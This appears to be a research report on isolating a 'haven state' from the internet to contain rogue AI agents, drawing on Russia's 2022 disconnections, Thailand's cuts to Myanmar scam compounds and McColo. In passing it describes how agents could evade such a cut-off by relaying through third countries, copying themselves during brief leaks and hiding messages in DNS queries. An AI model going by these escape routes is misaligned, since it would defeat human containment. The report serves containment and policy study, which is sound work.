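Trusin and colleagues looked for wider damage in the daily routing tables of five exchanges. They used registry data to identify the Russian networks and counted a network as lost if an exchange listed it on 19 February, before the invasion, but not on 29 April.

| Exchange | Russian networks | Lost | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 3,749 | 117 | 3.1% |
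| London (LINX) | 2,886 | 109 | 3.7% |
| Seattle | 419 | 61 | 14.5% |
| Amsterdam | 421 | 62 | 14.7% |
| São Paulo | 415 | 78 | 18.7% |

The average loss was 10.94%, but this gives the same weight to São Paulo's 415 networks as to Australia's 3,749. Pooling all five exchanges gives a loss of 5.4%. A lost network might still have been reachable through transit or another exchange. Over the same period new Russian networks appeared, and the total number of networks and address blocks rose. Trusin and colleagues suggest that the losses may simply reflect changes inside Russia, and they found no substantial damage to its connectivity. Ukraine lost an average of 11.12% by the same measure while bombing and cyberattacks were disrupting its networks, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how isolated a country is.

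The withdrawals may have slowed traffic somewhat. After the invasion, delays on Rostelecom and Transtelecom began to rise and fall each day, as often happens when a network is nearing capacity. Kazakhstan's main provider, which depends on Russian carriers, began to show the same pattern. Aben was not sure of the cause.

Foreign users lost more access through filtering than through missing routes. ThousandEyes found a Russian government website whose provider was discarding all traffic from abroad, and a large bank that refused connections from most other countries, probably as a defence against attacks. Networks elsewhere could filter a haven state's traffic the same way without waiting for carriers to withdraw. But such filters usually block traffic based on its apparent country of origin, so an agent could get around them by routing its traffic through a computer in a third country.

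In 2022 a few companies left Russia, a very well-connected country, while their competitors stayed. The result suggests that a coalition would achieve very little against a haven state of Russia's size unless almost everyone joined. It is a poor guide to a cut that every neighbouring network joined, or to a country with only two or three foreign links.

### Thailand and the scam compounds in Myanmar

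Thailand's action against scam compounds in Myanmar is the closest parallel to isolating a haven state. Criminal groups run these compounds in border areas where the central government is weak and armed groups protect them. The compounds cheat people worldwide through the internet, and many relied on Thai electricity, mobile signals and cables. On 5 February 2025, Thailand cut off power, internet and fuel to five areas, including the towns of Myawaddy and Tachileik, as Fortune (2025) reported.

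Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reports that the lights stayed on in at least one town, where residents seemed to be generating their own electricity. Deputy prime minister Anutin Charnvirakul had said that the areas might find other supplies, but that "no one can blame Thailand" any longer for supporting crime, according to Media Selangor's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025). By that standard, the cut could succeed even if the scams continued. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) reported the next day that the cut had disrupted households, hospitals and businesses in Myawaddy.

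The compounds turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Many already had terminals before the cut. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites a count by the charity International Justice Mission, which found 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The count doesn't show how much of that growth followed the cut, but national figures give a clearer idea of the timing. Starlink carried too little traffic to register among Myanmar's providers before February, but it ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October, according to Tuoi Tre News' *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025). Many Starlink users in Myanmar had nothing to do with scams, since large parts of the country have no other internet service.

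Unlike the cables, the Starlink terminals all depended on one company, SpaceX. In October 2025 it announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres, though it reportedly missed some at two compounds. On 2 July 2026 it began much broader restrictions. Displaced people, businesses and aid groups feared a communications blackout, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. Two weeks later 255 civil society groups asked SpaceX to target only the gangs (Burma News International, *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*).

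By August 2026 some compounds had gone back to cable. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* cites local sources who said that a Starlink connection could barely support two phones, and that gangs in the hills south of Myawaddy were using fibre-optic lines from the town. These lines ran through an active conflict zone. Some residents suspected that they also crossed Thai territory, but reporters could not confirm it. Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* reports that other gangs had begun moving to Payathonzu, one of the places Thailand had cut off in 2025.

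None of these reports measures how many people the compounds cheated before and after the cut, so its effect on the scams is unknown. Even with those figures, the effect would be hard to isolate, because a wider crackdown that began in the same month sent about 7,000 workers home. The later restrictions on Starlink did at least cost the gangs money. They had paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht on the black market for a terminal that normally sold for about 30,000.

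The gangs had people to smuggle dishes and lay cable, and armed allies to protect the work, whereas rogue agents would have to hire or deceive people to do this. A coalition isolating a whole country could also ask satellite companies to switch off every terminal there from the start, instead of leaving that gap open for eight months. On the other hand, a scammer needs a connection good enough to talk to victims all day, while an agent could wait for a link to come up and then send a copy of itself through it. The gangs eventually got around each cut, but a cut-off meant to gain 23 days only has to hold for that long. Nobody seems to have recorded how well connected the compounds were in the first weeks of February 2025, which would be the most useful evidence about containment.

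### McColo and the return of spam

A much smaller cut in 2008 reduced worldwide spam by roughly two thirds almost overnight. McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included the operators of several of the largest botnets, networks of infected computers that sent spam on command. The infected machines were all over the world, but servers at McColo controlled many of them. McColo's two main carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it on 11 November, after the Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs had shown them evidence of this.

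Four days after it was cut off, McColo briefly regained a connection through another carrier, TeliaSonera, and the operators of one botnet, Rustock, used the time to move their control to servers in Russia. Machines in another botnet, Srizbi, were programmed to try a changing series of domain names if they lost contact, until one worked. The security company FireEye registered those names first for a while, but gave up because of the cost, and the operators had their machines back by the end of November. Google's figures showed spam at about its old level by the second half of March 2009.

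Disconnecting one company, McColo, was worthwhile because it brought four months of relief and did very little harm to anyone else. But the carriers could do it because McColo was in the United States and had few links, which they supplied. A haven state would probably have more routes out. A leak of a few hours could matter just as much, since agents could use it to send out copies or arrange later contact.

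McColo's removal also worked because the infected computers could do nothing without instructions. A rogue agent outside the haven state would have its own copy of the model and could keep operating without instructions. Disconnecting the state would stop such agents only if they depended on something that ran there, such as a shared message board or stolen computing power, and investigators would need to know that before relying on a cut-off.

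## Whether exclusion drives a country to build its own internet

Critics of disconnection predict that an excluded country will build substitutes for what it has lost and keep them afterwards. Russia is the best test so far, because foreign companies have withdrawn services from it in stages since 2022 and researchers have measured how its websites changed. Nobody has cut Russia off completely, though, so its experience mainly shows how a country responds when it loses some foreign services but keeps others.

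### The law that came before the exclusions

Russia began preparing to run its network alone three years before Western companies left. On 14 December 2018, two senators and a deputy introduced the bill that became the sovereign internet law, and the lower house passed it at first reading by 334 votes to 47, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Another Step Forward Toward ‘Sovereign’ Russian Internet*. President Putin signed it in May 2019, and it took effect that November.

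The law required providers to install filtering equipment and, according to CircleID's summary, also put the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, in central control of Russian networks whenever something threatens the internet's stability or security. Roskomnadzor would then set operators' routing policies and coordinate their connections. Operators have to take part in regular exercises, and the law also created a monitoring centre and a national domain name system. *Why Russia Wants to Break the Internet* (Maçães, 2019) adds that the infrastructure had to keep working if Russian operators could not reach foreign root servers.

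The bill's explanatory note cited the "aggressive nature" of the United States' 2018 cybersecurity strategy. That strategy named Russia as an adversary, along with China, Iran and North Korea, but did not threaten to disconnect it. The Institute of Modern Russia, a think tank critical of the Kremlin, calls the strategy a formal pretext. It notes that the government had already spent five years discussing a fully isolated network, Chinese-style filtering and a separate internet for the BRICS countries. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) points to a domestic motive, saying the law could help the government prevent protests like those of 2011 to 2013 before the elections due in 2021 and 2024.

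Russia began building its own internet without first being excluded. If its stated reason was sincere, a hostile strategy document was enough to make it start, and an actual cut-off would presumably have pushed it harder. If the reason was a pretext, a government that wants this much control will build its own internet whether or not anyone excludes its country.

A country may also have the legal power to run its network alone without being able to do so. The Internet Society's *Russia's 'Sovereign Internet' Law* counts more than 5,000 networks in Russia, with many connections abroad. When the law took effect, Artem Kozlyuk, founder of RosKomSvoboda, told The Moscow Times (2019) that he did not share critics' fears that Russia would suddenly be cut off from the rest of the world.

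How often the regulator can take control depends on what counts as a threat. The November 2025 rules mention "external information influences", and if that phrase is read broadly, foreign news coverage could justify central control of routing even while the network was working perfectly. The rules came after more than three years of sanctions and withdrawals, so the timing would fit a reaction to exclusion. The wording fits that explanation less well, because a government worried about exclusion would prepare to lose its foreign links, and this provision deals with what arrives over links that still work.

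### Which services moved home in 2022

Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues (2022), in *Where .ru?*, measured whether the invasion of Ukraine and the withdrawals that followed led Russian websites to move to servers in Russia. They used daily lists of every domain under .ru and .рф, 11.7 million distinct names in all, from June 2017 to 25 May 2022, 90 days after the invasion. For each domain, they looked up the addresses of the website and its name servers, the machines that answer DNS queries about it, and used a commercial database to find which country each was in. They also tracked 107 domains on American or British sanctions lists and collected records of the certificates that Russian sites used.

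| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Websites hosted entirely in Russia | 71.0% (June 2017) | Slightly higher (May 2022) |
| Name servers entirely in Russia, all domains | 67.0% (June 2017) | 73.9% (May 2022) |
| Name servers entirely in Russia, sanctioned domains | About 61% (24 February 2022) | 93.8% (4 March 2022) |
| Share of new certificates from Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit | 91.6% (before the invasion) | 99.2% (after 26 March 2022) |

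Most Russian sites were already based in Russia, and few of the others moved there unless a supplier dropped them. The Swedish company Netnod stopped answering queries for 76,000 Russian domains on 3 March. These domains also had name servers in Russia, so almost overnight they were relying on Russian name servers alone. Nearly all the sanctioned domains that went from a mix of Russian and foreign name servers to only Russian ones had also been using Netnod.

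Russian domains that lost a foreign web host often moved to another foreign host. Sedo, a German company, hosted 164,000 Russian domains in early March. By late May, 98% of them had left, and a large group had moved to a host in the Netherlands. Cloudflare, which had said it would stay in Russia, kept 94% of its roughly 315,000 Russian domains and gained another 34,000.

Jonker and colleagues saw "little evidence of spontaneous or anticipatory repatriation" by operators who weren't forced to move. This suggests that seeing others lose their suppliers isn't enough to make a company prepare. Over the previous five years, Russian domains had become more dependent on name servers under foreign domains such as .com. But the lack of repatriation reflects website owners' decisions in the first three months, and a government may look further ahead. In March 2022 the Russian authorities ordered all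 state-owned sites to use only domestic hosting, internet providers and name servers.

Certificates are the clearest case in Russia of exclusion leading directly to a national substitute. Six of the ten largest certificate authorities serving Russian domains stopped issuing certificates to them, and two, DigiCert and Sectigo, revoked every certificate they had issued to a sanctioned domain. In March 2022 the Ministry of Digital Development announced its own certificate authority, apparently because DigiCert had revoked a certificate belonging to VTB, a large state-controlled bank. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) also attributes the new authority to the revocations.

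Hardly anyone used the Russian certificate authority. By mid-May 2022, internet-wide scans had found only 170 of its certificates, 36 of them on sanctioned domains. No major browser trusted the certificates. Russia's leading domain registrar, Ru-Center, advised customers in sanctioned industries to buy from GlobalSign, a Japanese authority, instead.

The position had barely changed four years later. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) examined about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates on 15 June 2026 and found the ministry's certificates on 17 of them. Let's Encrypt had 74% and GlobalSign 13.4%, about thirteen times its share worldwide. The survey may have missed some sites that use the state certificate, since some Russian banks and government sites refuse visitors from abroad, but even a hundred times as many such sites would have been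 about 1% of the sample.

### How the banks ran out of foreign certificates

In May 2026 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, tightened its requirements for checking customers against sanctions lists. Certificate authorities began to review existing certificates as well as new applications, according to Antipov (2026) in *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом. Российским сайтам снова показывают красную карточку*. GlobalSign started revoking Russian companies' certificates on 13 June. It has a Japanese owner but is registered in Belgium (ServerNews, 2026, *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями*), so European sanctions would apply to it directly.

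GlobalSign revoked 1,432 certificates on 18 June and 1,379 on 23 June, according to ComNews' *Сертификаты под нож. Иностранные удостоверяющие центры отозвали SSL-сертификаты российских компаний* (2026). The affected companies included the oil producer Rosneft and the lender Gazprombank. Many customers moved to HARICA, a certificate authority run by Greek universities.

HARICA at first refused to revoke any certificates. It issues them automatically to whoever controls a domain, so they don't identify a company. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) reports that HARICA argued it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". It then revoked 1,235 certificates within one second on 20 July and 1,577 within one second on 25 July. On 27 July, a Greek regulator appeared to confirm that the disputed certificates were gone and referred the case to the country's financial sanctions unit.

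Within days the affected companies had moved again, to the Chinese authority TrustAsia. On Friday 31 July, seven banks, including VTB and Sber, Russia's largest, still had TrustAsia certificates on their websites. By the following Monday all seven were using the ministry's. Mediazona does not explain why they left TrustAsia, but it may have started revoking Russian certificates by then, since it appears in later counts of authorities that did. Some banks moved only partly, such as T-Bank, which put a state certificate on its older address, tinkoff.ru, and kept one from Let's Encrypt on its main address, tbank.ru.

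The revocations continued through the autumn, almost daily from September but in smaller numbers. In early November GlobalSign warned Ru-Center of another wave that could affect dozens of organisations. When this became public on 12 November, Ru-Center's running total was 10,974 revoked certificates and about 1,300 affected organisations, according to CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026). GlobalSign accounted for 4,830 of the certificates, HARICA for 3,456 and the Italian authority Actalis for 930. *Санкции догнали российский бизнес за рубежом. Иностранные центры отозвали 220 SSL-сертификатов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the total had reached about 11,300 by 18 November, with six banks holding about 2,100 of those certificates.

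These figures are rough. A count through 15 September included only 614 revocations by HARICA, about half the number it reportedly revoked in a single second on 20 July, so the breakdown by certificate authority is doubtful. The totals probably also include routine changes. Of 220 certificates revoked on Russian companies' sites in neighbouring countries' domains, 77 had simply been replaced by new ones. A site whose certificate is revoked may also lose no visitors if it installs a new one in time.

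Still, sanctioned firms were running out of foreign companies willing to issue them certificates. On 20 November Actalis revoked the certificates of nearly twenty domains belonging to Sber's subsidiary in Belarus. The subsidiary obtained another from the South Korean company NAVER, valid from the same day, but soon lost that too. A week earlier ComNews had reported that a foreign certificate held by a sanctioned financial company could now be expected to last almost no time.

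Meanwhile the state made its own system harder to avoid. A law of 26 June gave the state authority a firmer legal basis, and the security service, the FSB, was to keep a register of browsers required to include the authority's certificates, according to CNews' *ФСБ создаст реестр браузеров, обязанных устанавливать российские сертификаты безопасности* (2026). A draft decree published in November would require public bodies and state enterprises to use the certificates, possibly from March 2027, but leave private companies free to choose. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет по паспорту. В России создают государственную систему цифрового доверия*, describes the plan as a reorganisation of the existing authority.

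Exclusion also led banks to support the state certificate, which they had avoided for four years, because they now had customers who could not open their websites in Chrome or Safari. In October the Association of Russian Banks asked the ministry to make the state's root certificates install automatically with mobile apps, according to CNews' *Банкиры требуют предустанавливать на смартфоны российские сертификаты безопасности вместе с банковскими приложениями* (2026).

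### How a state root certificate lets the state read traffic

A root certificate is the one that makes an authority's other certificates valid. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of roots they trust. Any authority on that list can issue a trusted certificate for any domain, even if the domain's owner has never dealt with it. A person who installs the Russian ministry's root to reach a bank therefore also allows the ministry to issue trusted certificates for Gmail.

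To read that person's email, the state would first divert the connection to one of its own machines. It could use the DNS servers it controls, which can return a false address, or the filtering equipment that the 2019 law placed inside providers' networks. The machine would present a certificate for Gmail signed by the ministry. The browser would find the ministry on its list, show no warning and set up an encrypted connection. The machine would then decrypt each message, copy it, encrypt it again and pass it to the real Gmail, and do the same with the replies, so the user would see a normal inbox.

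Antipov points out that installing the root certificate does not decrypt any traffic by itself. The state would still have to issue a false certificate and intercept the connection. Mediazona shows that Russia can do both, but gives no example of it having done so.

In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a certificate for Google's main domain, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran, according to *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018). In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state-issued root certificate. Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it because it would have let the government inspect citizens' traffic.

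Browser makers could do the same to Russia's root. That would protect people who had installed it in Chrome or Safari, but it might also send them to Yandex Browser, a Russian browser with the root built in. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* quotes the ministry recommending either the root or that browser. Some apps accept only one particular certificate, so they would reject a false one. Outsiders might struggle to detect misuse of the root. Most authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where anyone can look for suspicious ones, but Jonker and colleagues found in 2022 that the Russian authority did not.

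The revocations were meant to pressure sanctioned companies, but they have also given millions of bank customers a practical reason to install something that could expose all their traffic to the state.

### How much of this exclusion caused

The timing suggests that exclusion caused the banks to switch. The state certificate had been available for free since 2022, but the banks adopted it only after losing or leaving three foreign suppliers in about seven weeks. Sber and VTB strengthen the case because the state controls both. If government pressure had been enough, they should have been among the first to switch, yet they used foreign certificates for four years.

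Comparing Russian companies with each other is even more informative, because they all faced the same government, war and laws. Those that kept access to a foreign certificate authority mostly stayed with it, and some that lost access moved to the state's. T-Bank did both, staying with a foreign authority on one domain and moving to the state's on another.

But the banks' search also shows that companies are reluctant to leave the shared system. They tried certificate authorities in Japan, Greece and China before turning to their own ministry, and Sber's Belarusian subsidiary tried Italy and South Korea. A company whose certificate only Russian browsers recognise loses customers, even if the government approves of the certificate. If the foreign authorities took these companies back, many would probably return.

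The system the state builds around the certificates may be harder to undo. The June law came 13 days after GlobalSign's first revocations, so officials had probably been drafting it beforehand. The planned obligation on public bodies applies whether or not foreign certificates are available. The revocations made people willing to use a system the government already wanted. A government with no interest in monitoring its citizens might have found a foreign certificate authority outside the sanctions, or built a national one that published its records and that browsers would accept.

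Exclusion explains most of what happened with certificates in Russia. The state had been trying to separate and failing until foreign companies closed off the alternatives. Exclusion also explains some of the movement of name servers in 2022. It explains very little about routing, which Russia was separating anyway. The law came before the exclusion, and Russia never had to manage without foreign links.

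Iran also has both sanctions and a national network, but it is harder to tell there whether the sanctions led to the network. Iranian officials began planning the National Information Network, a domestic network intended to work without foreign links, in the mid-2000s. Foreign companies have long refused Iranian customers, sometimes when sanctions did not require it, as Badiei found. This gives Iranian firms a reason to host their services at home even if they don't support the project. But American sanctions are older than the network, so there is no period without them to compare, and the government has wanted a way to silence protests for much of that time. Even so, after decades of partial exclusion and under a government that wanted more control, Iran stayed in the shared address system during its 2026 blackouts.

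### What a complete cut-off would change

Russia's excluded companies could go elsewhere, which delayed the national substitute by four years. A complete cut-off of a haven state would close every foreign option on the same day. Companies there would need domestic replacements for whatever stopped working. How soon each service stopped would depend on technical details that nobody chose with an emergency in mind.

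Let's Encrypt certificates are usually valid for 90 days, and most software renews them when about 30 days remain. Any certificate renewed on that schedule would still be valid at the end of a 23-day cut-off like the one in the earlier example. After 90 days, all of them would have expired, and in a country with Russia's mix of suppliers, about three-quarters of websites would need a new certificate authority reachable from inside the border.

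Domain names would fail sooner. In May 2022, about a quarter of Russian domains used at least one name server under .com. Those with no domestic alternative would stop working within days, as stored records expired. Their owners would have to move to domestic name servers almost immediately, even if they expected the cut-off to be short.

The outsiders could reduce this pressure by leaving open a narrow, monitored link for DNS queries and certificate renewals, which need very little capacity. Like any slow link, it would hinder copying more than coordination, since agents could hide short messages in DNS queries, as criminals already do.

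The country would also need a substitute to switch to. Russian banks could change certificates over a weekend because the ministry had been running its own certificate authority since 2022. A haven state without one would have to build it during the emergency or accept browser warnings until the links came back. It would then have a strong reason to keep a substitute ready, because its companies, unlike the Russian banks, would have learned that every foreign supplier could disappear at the same time.

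Whether they came back to the shared system would depend partly on the suppliers. In April 2022, the US Treasury exempted a range of internet services from its sanctions on Russia, and Jonker and colleagues saw no clear change over the next few weeks in certificate authorities' willingness to issue certificates. A few weeks is too short to prove much, but lifting a legal restriction evidently doesn't oblige a company to resume business with a customer it considers risky. A coalition that promised to reconnect a haven state could order its own carriers to restore the links, but it would have much less control over whether certificate authorities, hosting companies and software suppliers returned. Each one that stayed away would give the country a reason to keep a domestic substitute.

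## Whether other governments would copy the cut-off or build rival institutions

Other governments would have more time to respond to a cut-off than the haven state itself. Opponents of disconnection expect some of them to copy it and others to build institutions that the coalition could not use against them. No coalition has ever isolated a whole country from the internet, so the evidence on both points comes from smaller cuts, diplomacy and banking.

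### How one cut-off could excuse others

A government could borrow the coalition's justification. Feldstein describes such a case in *Government Internet Shutdowns Are Changing. How Should Citizens and Democracies Respond?* On 4 March 2022 Russia's internet regulator announced that it would block Facebook and Twitter, and ten days later it added Instagram. It said the blocks responded to the platforms' limits on Russian state media, and accused Facebook of "discrimination". The invasion of Ukraine gave the Kremlin its own reasons to block the platforms, so their limits, though real, probably influenced how it justified the blocks more than its decision to impose them.

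Rogue AI would be a better excuse for an internet shutdown than most, because the claim would be hard to check. A government could say that dangerous agents were running in a restive province, or in a neighbouring country it had a border dispute with. When Russia shut down mobile internet in some regions in 2025, citing the threat of drones, journalists could check whether drones had attacked there. Evidence of rogue agents, by contrast, would be technical and probably secret, and nobody outside could look for it once the network was down.

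Rogue AI may not add much as an excuse for shutdowns, because the usual ones, national security and public safety, already cover almost anything. It would matter more where someone can overrule the government. In Kenya, which has blocked Telegram during school exams three years running, a bloggers' association and its partners have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court, according to Rosson and Anthonio. A judge can question whether preventing cheating requires blocking an app, but would probably hesitate to overrule a ministry that said AI agents were copying themselves abroad every hour.

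A cut-off could also weaken the coalition's standing to criticise others. On 17 December 2025, UN members adopted by consensus the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), in which they stressed the importance of "refraining from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". They made no exception for emergencies or for networks abroad. The text isn't binding, but other governments would quote it to any coalition member that later complained about a shutdown.

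In 2024 France did something similar on a small scale when it blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots. France belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that have promised to defend internet freedom, and TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* describes the block as the first by a Western democracy in the group. Rosson and Anthonio count 94 blocks of social media and messaging platforms in 2025, up from 77 in 2024. But the number had already risen from 58 in 2023, so the increase is weak evidence that other governments followed France.

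Other critics of shutdowns would keep their standing because they would have had no part in the cut-off. They include Access Now, the Kenyan litigants and the West African court that ruled against Senegal. Rosson and Anthonio also report that the International Criminal Court formally recognised a link between shutdowns and crimes against humanity in 2025. But governments can back their criticism with trade and aid, which campaigners can't, so their silence would be a real loss.

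The cut-off could also spread because the officials who carried it out would know how to do it again. To isolate a haven state, a coalition would have to draft legal orders, identify the carriers that matter and persuade satellite companies to switch off terminals across the country. Thailand, for example, cut off areas of Myanmar over scam compounds in February 2025. Teng (2025) reported in *Thailand Proposes Power, Internet Cuts At Cambodia Border To Tackle Transnational Crimes* that by 9 June, during a border dispute with Cambodia, Thailand's border security centre had proposed doing the same to places on the Cambodian side.

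A new cut-off tool may matter most for satellite internet. Rosson and Anthonio record 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, compared with four in 2024. Authorities mostly confiscated dishes, arrested their owners or made the service illegal. In Syria, the communications ministry's confiscations affected more than 5,000 people. These methods are slow and miss many terminals, whereas the company that runs the satellites can disable terminals remotely. If a company did that across a whole country at a coalition's request, other governments would ask it to do the same for them, and it would find those requests harder to refuse.

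### Whether governments imitate each other

Domestic crises explain much of the timing of shutdowns. A study led by Bischof (2023) combined shutdown records with outage measurements for 155 countries from January 2018 to August 2021. Protests made a shutdown on a given day about 9 times as likely, elections 16 times and coups roughly 300 times. The same events did not make accidental outages more likely, which suggests the researchers distinguished shutdowns from accidents reasonably well.

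These multiples apply to a low base rate. The study recorded 219 national shutdowns, or about one for every 950 days that a country was observed. Sixteen times that rate is still a daily chance below 2%, so most elections pass with the internet on. Even in a crisis, someone has to decide to shut the internet down, and a foreign example could influence that decision.

*Censorship Diffusion*, a study of 96 countries, distinguishes between the belief that censorship is normal and the expertise to carry it out, either of which one state might pick up from another. It looks for the spread of both among geographical neighbours, trading partners and military allies. Cutting a country off from outside would teach censors very little, since governments already control their own carriers, so any effect would have to come through the belief that cutting people off is acceptable. A large alliance might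 spread that belief further than a single repressive neighbour does.

The evidence is better for a related kind of restriction, laws against non-governmental organisations. Glasius, Schalk and De Lange studied these laws in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. They found consistent support for the idea that states imitated laws passed elsewhere in their region, and very little for the idea that they were reacting to unrest there. Shutdown orders may be harder to imitate, though, because they often aren't public, while officials can copy a law almost word for word.

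Governments also choose whom to learn from. In *The Transnational Diffusion of Digital Authoritarianism*, Yilmaz, Mamouri and colleagues trace Türkiye's controls to its own earlier experience of unrest and to Russian and Chinese examples, with Western companies supplying some of the means. A government like Türkiye's already has plenty of models, so a coalition's example might matter less to it than to countries that look to the coalition's members for guidance. Those countries have mostly imposed few shutdowns or none.

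### Cuts imposed across borders

Outsiders already interrupt other countries' internet access. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 18 shutdowns in 2025 to seven perpetrators outside the place affected:

| Who cut access | Where | Shutdowns | Means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | Gaza | 7 | Attacks on remaining services during ground operations |
| Russia | Ukraine | 3 | Missile strikes on energy infrastructure |
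| Ukrainian hackers | Russia | 2 | Cyberattacks on two large providers |
| Thailand | Myanmar's border areas | 2 | Orders to stop internet, phone and power supply |
| Thailand | Cambodia | 1 | Order to Thai providers |
| China | Villages in Kachin State, Myanmar | 1 | Withdrawal of mobile internet and phone lines |
| A hacker group | Houthi-held Yemen | 1 | Cyberattack |
| Cameroon | Central African Republic | 1 | Suspected tampering where an undersea cable comes ashore |

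Most of these were acts of war. Only Thailand and China withdrew a service they had been supplying, which is what a coalition would ask its carriers to do. The Central African Republic apparently lost access by accident, because its traffic reaches the sea through Cameroon, where the authorities were dealing with protests over an election.

Rosson and Anthonio describe cross-border shutdowns as a growing trend, but their count fell from the 2024 figure. Access Now recorded at least 25 that year, by eight perpetrators and affecting 13 countries, according to TechRadar. One year's fall proves little, but the cuts in Gaza and Ukraine have been in the news for years and have not obviously led many other governments to copy them. Those cuts may be a poor guide to what would follow if a coalition isolated a haven state, because nobody presents bombing a power station as a rule that other states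 may follow. A coalition would publish its reasons and claim to act for everyone, which could make its example more persuasive.

Cambodia's reaction to Thailand is more informative about what a threatened government does. On the night of 12 June 2025, three days after the Thai proposal, Prime Minister Hun Manet announced that Cambodian operators would stop buying Thai bandwidth at midnight. *The Prime Minister of Cambodia said that Cambodia could provide sufficient Internet* (Chuon, 2025) reports that Hun Manet referred to threats from "extremist groups" in Thailand and said he wanted to spare the Thai side the difficulty of deciding. The telecommunications minister said the disconnection would cost Thailand up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the state news agency AKP (2025).

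The operators immediately described the change in terms of sovereignty. B2B Cambodia's *Cambodia’s Major Telecom Operators Announce International IP Transit Rerouting Amid Border Tensions* (2025) reported that Smart Axiata told customers it was moving to "more secure and sovereign connectivity routes". But its competitor Metfone kept its service running over links through Vietnam and Laos, with up to 1.1 terabits per second of backup capacity. Cambodia had replaced one foreign supplier with others. Radio Free Asia's *Cambodia cuts internet from Thailand as tensions grow after border clash* (2025) reported that businesses complained of slow speeds, but the country stayed on the global internet.

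The break was also less complete than either side suggested. Globe's *Thailand cuts telecom links to Cambodia to tackle scam rings* reports that private Thai operators kept providing services in Cambodia until Thailand's regulator ordered them to stop. An operator could still apply to continue if it explained what the service was for and how scammers might misuse it. Bangkok Post's *Thailand cuts all internet links to Cambodia* reports that a senior Thai police officer later credited the measures with reducing cybercrime. Thailand had also sealed the border, so the reduction can't be attributed to the telecoms cut alone.

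Cambodia's response supports part of what opponents of disconnection fear. A threat alone led its government to rearrange its international links within days and describe the result as independence. But the response is poor evidence for fragmentation, because Cambodia still had other neighbours willing to connect it.

### What governments have asked for at the UN and the ITU

States that want more control over the internet's shared functions had a good opportunity to press for it in 2025, when the UN was reviewing the outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society (held in 2003 and 2005) in a process known as WSIS+20. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, Russia and some governments from the Global South were unhappy that non-governmental bodies run the internet from day to day. They wanted the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum with no authority over names or addresses,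 to include a governments-only track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations.

They got much less. The General Assembly made the forum permanent and invited it to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". It also declared that internet governance must remain multistakeholder and reaffirmed the need to prevent fragmentation. The result was fragile, as governments had challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs in a late draft and the United States had come close to demanding a vote.

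Governments also interpret the agreement differently. The RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, said the document favours consolidating a multilateral approach, meaning one led by governments. Global Partners Digital (2025) recorded a complaint from the G77, a large group of developing countries, that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly make decisions that affect its members. Disconnecting a country from outside would be the strongest example yet of such a decision, especially if the haven state were a G77 member and the coalition were mostly rich countries.

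Another venue is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency, where only governments vote. Its member states met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Some had proposed giving the agency a larger role in DNS security, internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. At the end of November, the ITU had not said publicly what became of these proposals. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that African states had separately asked to change how the ITU's telecommunications treaty is reviewed. That request concerned only the review process, so it would not have moved any of ICANN's functions.

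Russia, one of the states that most want a larger role for governments, failed in Doha to win seats on the ITU's council and its Radio Regulations Board. It received 72 votes for the council, and its candidate for the board received 58, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). Russia had first lost both places in 2022, and ComNews notes that its next chance will come in 2030. The votes were partly a judgement on the war in Ukraine, but they still suggest that many governments with complaints about ICANN would not follow Russia into a rival institution.

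BRICS, the group that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has taken a similar position for longer. At the 2015 summit in Ufa, its leaders said that states should participate equally in how the internet develops and operates. In 2017 Russia's Security Council told the government to look into a backup system of root servers that would serve BRICS countries independently of ICANN. The Russian press reported a deadline of August 2018, but the group has not put such a system into public use. In 2025 its leaders discussed a feasibility study for undersea cables between members. Such cables would protect them better against a carrier boycott than separate root servers would.

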